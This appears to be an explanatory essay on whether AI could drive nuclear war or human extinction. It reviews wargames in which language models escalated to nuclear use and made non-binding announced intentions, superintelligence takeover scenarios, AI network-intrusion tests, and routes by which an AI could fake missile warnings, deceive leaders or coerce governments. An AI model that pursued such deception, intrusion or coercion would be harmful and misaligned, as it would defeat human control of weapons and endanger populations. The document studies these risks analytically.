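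Besides giving the political reasons covered earlier, Singer argues that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets, which is how the United States, Israel and Iran all used it in their 2026 war. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

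This is good evidence about what militaries want now. It is less useful as a forecast, because the pressure in the Center's story comes from having too little time to respond to an attack, regardless of how hard the targets are to find.

Singer thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely. One reason is arms racing. China has long deterred the United States with far fewer warheads, but leaders seem to think that coming second in AI means losing everything, possibly for good. Another is misperception. AI-generated images have already fooled American and Pakistani leaders. Governments may also overrate new weapons, as they did before the First World War, when they wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker.

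The last danger is a shorter warning time. Hypersonic glide weapons can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the other side detects them later. Singer estimates that they cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. AI's role here is rather indirect, since it mainly helps to steer the weapon.

But in the Center's story, a fast, stealthy weapon is what leads officials to automate retaliation. Singer and the Center agree about much of the pressure on leaders but disagree about how leaders will respond. Singer expects them to keep the decision for themselves because they trust their own judgement more than anyone else's. The Center expects fear of a surprise attack to eventually make them give it up. No government has yet faced this choice with an AI it considered better than its generals, so there is no precedent to show which view is right.

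A possibility between these two is that leaders could come to rely on AI so heavily that they would launch if it told them to, a worry Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*. Singer thinks leaders would not follow advice against their own judgement. That is probably true of a president who has time to form a judgement, but it is less reassuring if the president has only eight minutes left and the same AI has interpreted the warning.

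Singer also cites the Biden–Xi agreement and the American policy of human control in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Both are useful, but neither is a strong barrier. Congress can change the American policy, and the agreement with China is a statement by two leaders, with no inspections to verify compliance. Singer admits that governments could change or ignore such rules, so his argument rests mainly on politics.

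### What happened when AI models played a nuclear crisis?

Singer opens by disputing the importance of a widely reported King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In the study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention, which did not have to be honest, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

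According to Payne, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for military targets) in 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21. Singer writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which sounds like 95% of their decisions. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) adds to the confusion by using the same number for nuclear threats and alerts, which both sides also made in 95% of the games.

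The figure for nuclear use may also be too high. Payne counts every action from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, but two of the higher actions are only threats to attack cities. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three separate games with no later strike, the true figure would still be very high, at 17 out of 21, or 81%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a random accident built into the game escalated.

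The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. An all-out attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a side that attacked alone could win. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, but conceding usually made losing more likely.

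The rules cannot explain all the results, because the models behaved differently under them. In its four games against other models without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In its eight games with a deadline, it crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use every time and won six. This gives some support to the Center's concern about time pressure and shows that a model can seem cautious in one test and be aggressive in the next. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot be sure the deadlines alone caused the change.

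The study had no human players, so it cannot show that AI is more willing than people to start a nuclear war, though Singer accepts this claim from a newspaper headline. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But we cannot estimate the likelihood of a real nuclear war from 21 games with fictional countries, played by models that their makers have since replaced.

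Payne and Singer disagree less than the headlines suggest. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne is more concerned about the advice AI systems already give military planners, and expects that advice to increase as the systems improve.

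## Would a hostile superintelligence need nuclear weapons, and would they be enough?

In the Center for AI Safety's account, nuclear war begins when governments trust machines too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worries more about a superintelligence killing everyone for its own purposes, and nuclear weapons play almost no part in how he thinks it would do so. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND are much more sceptical about AI causing extinction, but in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) they also concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone.

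### Why it might build something better

Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses nuclear physics mainly as an analogy. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, so the reaction kept growing. At 0.9994 it would have died out. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to improve itself might cross a similar threshold and very quickly become far more intelligent.

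The AI in the chapter then uses molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, to act on the world. It designs the first ones itself and gets people to make them without knowing what they are. After that, Yudkowsky argues, it would not need robot armies or blackmail. It would also have a reason to hurry, because if it thought much faster than we do, waiting for people to do physical work would seem extremely slow. Bostrom (2009), then a philosopher at Oxford, also thought that nanotechnology might lead to weapons that "dwarf" thermonuclear bombs.

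In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that an AI might gain power by manipulating politics or markets, or by hacking into weapons humans have already built. He does not single out nuclear weapons, though his wording covers them. With these methods the AI would not need to invent new weapons, but he thinks they could be "unnecessarily slow" compared with building its own tools at the molecular scale. In his main takeover story, the AI prepares new weapons in secret and then strikes everywhere at once. He adds that an AI sure of winning might not attack at all, and that people would instead die when its construction projects destroyed their habitat.

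Yudkowsky used nanotechnology again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He presents it as a minimum because an AI much smarter than he is should find a method at least as good. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compares us to Aztecs who had never seen a gun and so could not have guessed how the Spanish would fight. In the book's example story, an AI called Sable spreads an engineered disease and gains power as people come to depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that humanity would lose, not that events would go this way.

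An AI might also avoid nuclear war while it still depends on power stations, chip factories and people to run them, because the war would destroy many of them. *AGI Ruin* only implies this, by having the AI make itself independent of human infrastructure before it kills anyone.

This argument is reasonable for a superintelligence, but it is very hard to test. Whenever a critic finds a flaw in a plan, Yudkowsky can answer that the AI would think of a better one. The argument also has little bearing on a less capable AI, which might have to rely on existing weapons.

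### Why Yudkowsky would risk a nuclear war

In March 2023 Yudkowsky turned this view into a policy proposal in TIME magazine. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* calls for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that break it. He argues that governments should also say openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and accept some risk of such an exchange to enforce the ban. Some readers took this as a call to drop nuclear bombs on data centres, which the article does not propose.

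Ranking AI as a greater danger than nuclear war makes sense if superhuman AI would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, and a nuclear war would leave survivors. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people and AI would kill all 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, removing one percentage point of AI risk would justify accepting up to 1.6 points of extra nuclear risk. Counting future generations too would justify accepting far more.

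Critics mostly reject the premise. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, complained in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that people were proposing air strikes and even nuclear war because of a theory that makes no testable predictions. Vermeer objects that shutting AI down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits, and that they clearly care a lot.

Andreessen is right that the theory is hard to test, but that does not make the risk zero, and even a small chance of extinction would justify some precautions. A more practical weakness of the proposal is that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres, like the sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, could start an AI-driven war and might not stop AI for good. If the survivors built the same AI twenty years later, the world would have suffered both disasters.

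### The weapons that already exist

Nuclear war still appears on popular lists of ways AI could end humanity. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions it alongside an unstoppable disease and an Earth covered in paper-clip factories.

One reason to take the nuclear scenario seriously is that nuclear weapons exist and work, while nobody has built the molecular machines Yudkowsky describes. In 2001 the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build a general-purpose machine of this kind, because the "fingers" it used to place atoms would also be made of atoms and so would be too thick and too sticky. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, replied that his designs did not use such fingers and that living cells already build complicated molecules with tiny machines. Smalley answered that cells do this in water and with a limited range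 of materials.

Smalley may well be right, but an AI would still have options besides nuclear weapons. Engineering a disease doesn't require a general-purpose molecular machine, and the RAND researchers could not rule out that such a disease could cause extinction. Nuclear weapons also have a drawback, because an AI would have to get past the people and equipment that control them.

### Breaking into a launch system

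The best current evidence of how well AI can break into networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that it took five months to build. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

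The conditions helped the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. It also had nothing to lose by failing, whereas a misaligned AI caught inside a military network might not get a second try.

Other tests had mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, but none of the "Elite" ones. An Anthropic model successfully attacked a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so AI's hacking skill is not limited to office networks.

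None of these tests involved a system like the ones that launch nuclear missiles. Launch systems are isolated from the internet and use equipment that few outsiders have seen. American crews also have to check the codes in a launch order and turn keys before a land-based missile can leave its silo. An intruder would need to get onto the isolated network, then either forge an order that convinces the crews or find a way to launch without them.

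Isolating a system from the internet doesn't always protect it. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian uranium plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. But breaking a machine is easier than making it carry out a complicated order correctly, so an AI that got into a launch system might find it much easier to stop missiles from firing than to fire them. In October 2010 an equipment fault cut a launch centre's normal contact with 50 American missiles for most of an hour, and none launched.

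That could still be dangerous, because a government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might think an attack had begun. The AI would then have caused a crisis by deceiving people.

### Deceiving the people in charge

Deception avoids many of these obstacles, because the people with the codes would launch the weapons themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes two forms of deception from the RAND report. "Hard" disinformation gives decision-makers false technical data, such as a fake missile warning. "Soft" disinformation persuades them that a strike is necessary, for example with false messages about an enemy's plans.

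On 9 November 1979, a training exercise accidentally got into the live US warning computers, which displayed a huge false Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. An AI would have to falsify the satellite and radar data too to get past a check like that.

Soft disinformation is harder to catch, because a leader who has spent months coming to believe that a rival is about to attack may order a strike even when every sensor is working. The Future of Life Institute (2023) warned that AI-generated disinformation could drive nuclear escalation. But AI may also help defenders. In a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new pathways to nuclear use among the risks of new technology and greater confidence in warnings among its benefits.

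Deception seems more likely to work than intrusion, mainly because the AI would have to fool only one leader. But it would give the AI much less control. If it tricked a president into attacking Russia, military planners would already have chosen most of the targets, and Russia would decide how to respond. Military plans are designed to win or deter a war, not to kill everyone on Earth.

### Would every warhead be enough?

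In the RAND study, Vermeer and his colleagues set aside the problem of control and asked how much damage the weapons could do. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working through nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

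In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer argues that even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. Humans are too numerous and spread out to target directly, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. If the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

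The study's assumption favors the AI. Most of those warheads are not deployed, and some are waiting to be dismantled, so people would have to bring them out of storage.

The dinosaur comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a nuclear winter could be much milder than that disaster and still kill every human. A better reason to expect humanity to survive is that it would take few people to continue the species. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough, and points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. A nuclear war that killed 90% of humanity, which Tegmark thinks possible, would leave about 800 million.

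Other researchers are less confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats extinction as a possible result of the famine that would follow. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that considers nuclear war a possible but unlikely cause of extinction this century. Their disagreement with Vermeer is limited, since he claims only that some people would "most likely" survive.

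The RAND researchers also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the goal of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

Yudkowsky and Bostrom would dispute that an AI needs the goal of killing everyone, since they think it could do so as a side effect of pursuing something else. That may be true of an AI that covers the planet in factories, but it is much less plausible for one that uses nuclear weapons, which would leave many people alive unless someone set out to find and kill them.

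RAND's other findings give Yudkowsky some support. The researchers could not rule out extinction through disease, and they thought deliberately heating the climate could make the Earth uninhabitable, although it was unclear how AI would help. Nuclear war was the only one of the three methods for which they found no plausible way to cause extinction, so an AI that wanted everyone dead would do better to choose another method.

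### What could happen to the survivors

A nuclear war that left survivors could still be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered. The survivors would have lost most of their industry, and earlier generations have already used up much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. But they would have books, a lot of scrap metal and perhaps some countries that still functioned. In a 2022 study of island refuges, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow enough food in a nuclear winter.

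Survivors would also have thousands of years to rebuild. The loss would be permanent only if every attempt failed, in every region. The RAND researchers say this could happen if a small, weakened population did not survive the next natural disaster. That is a real danger, but nobody knows how large it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines what would separate a recoverable disaster from a permanent one, and deliberately does not estimate a probability of extinction.

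An AI that survived the war could prevent any recovery or hunt down the remaining people. It could also combine methods. The RAND researchers point out that a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres.

But the AI would have to outlive the society that kept it running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, includes the sceptical argument that powerful AI will arrive before AI that can maintain itself. If such an AI brought down civilisation, it would stop running while some humans survived. An AI that could maintain itself would have its own robots, factories and power supplies, and would probably also have better weapons than nuclear ones. Nuclear war would be most useful to an AI that could survive the collapse but could not yet invent anything better. That stage might be short, or an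 AI might skip it.

An AI might not have to fire the weapons. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed the country over to Germany before morning. If an AI could force every major government to surrender this way, humanity might lose control of its future with very few deaths. That would be an existential catastrophe, but RAND's test would miss it.

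Nuclear threats have a poor record of winning major concessions. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing concessions with threats. One reason is that carrying out a nuclear threat usually harms the state that made it. An AI's threats might be more believable, because it has no cities or citizens to lose. But it would still have data centres to lose, and as long as it needed people to run them, those people could threaten to switch it off.
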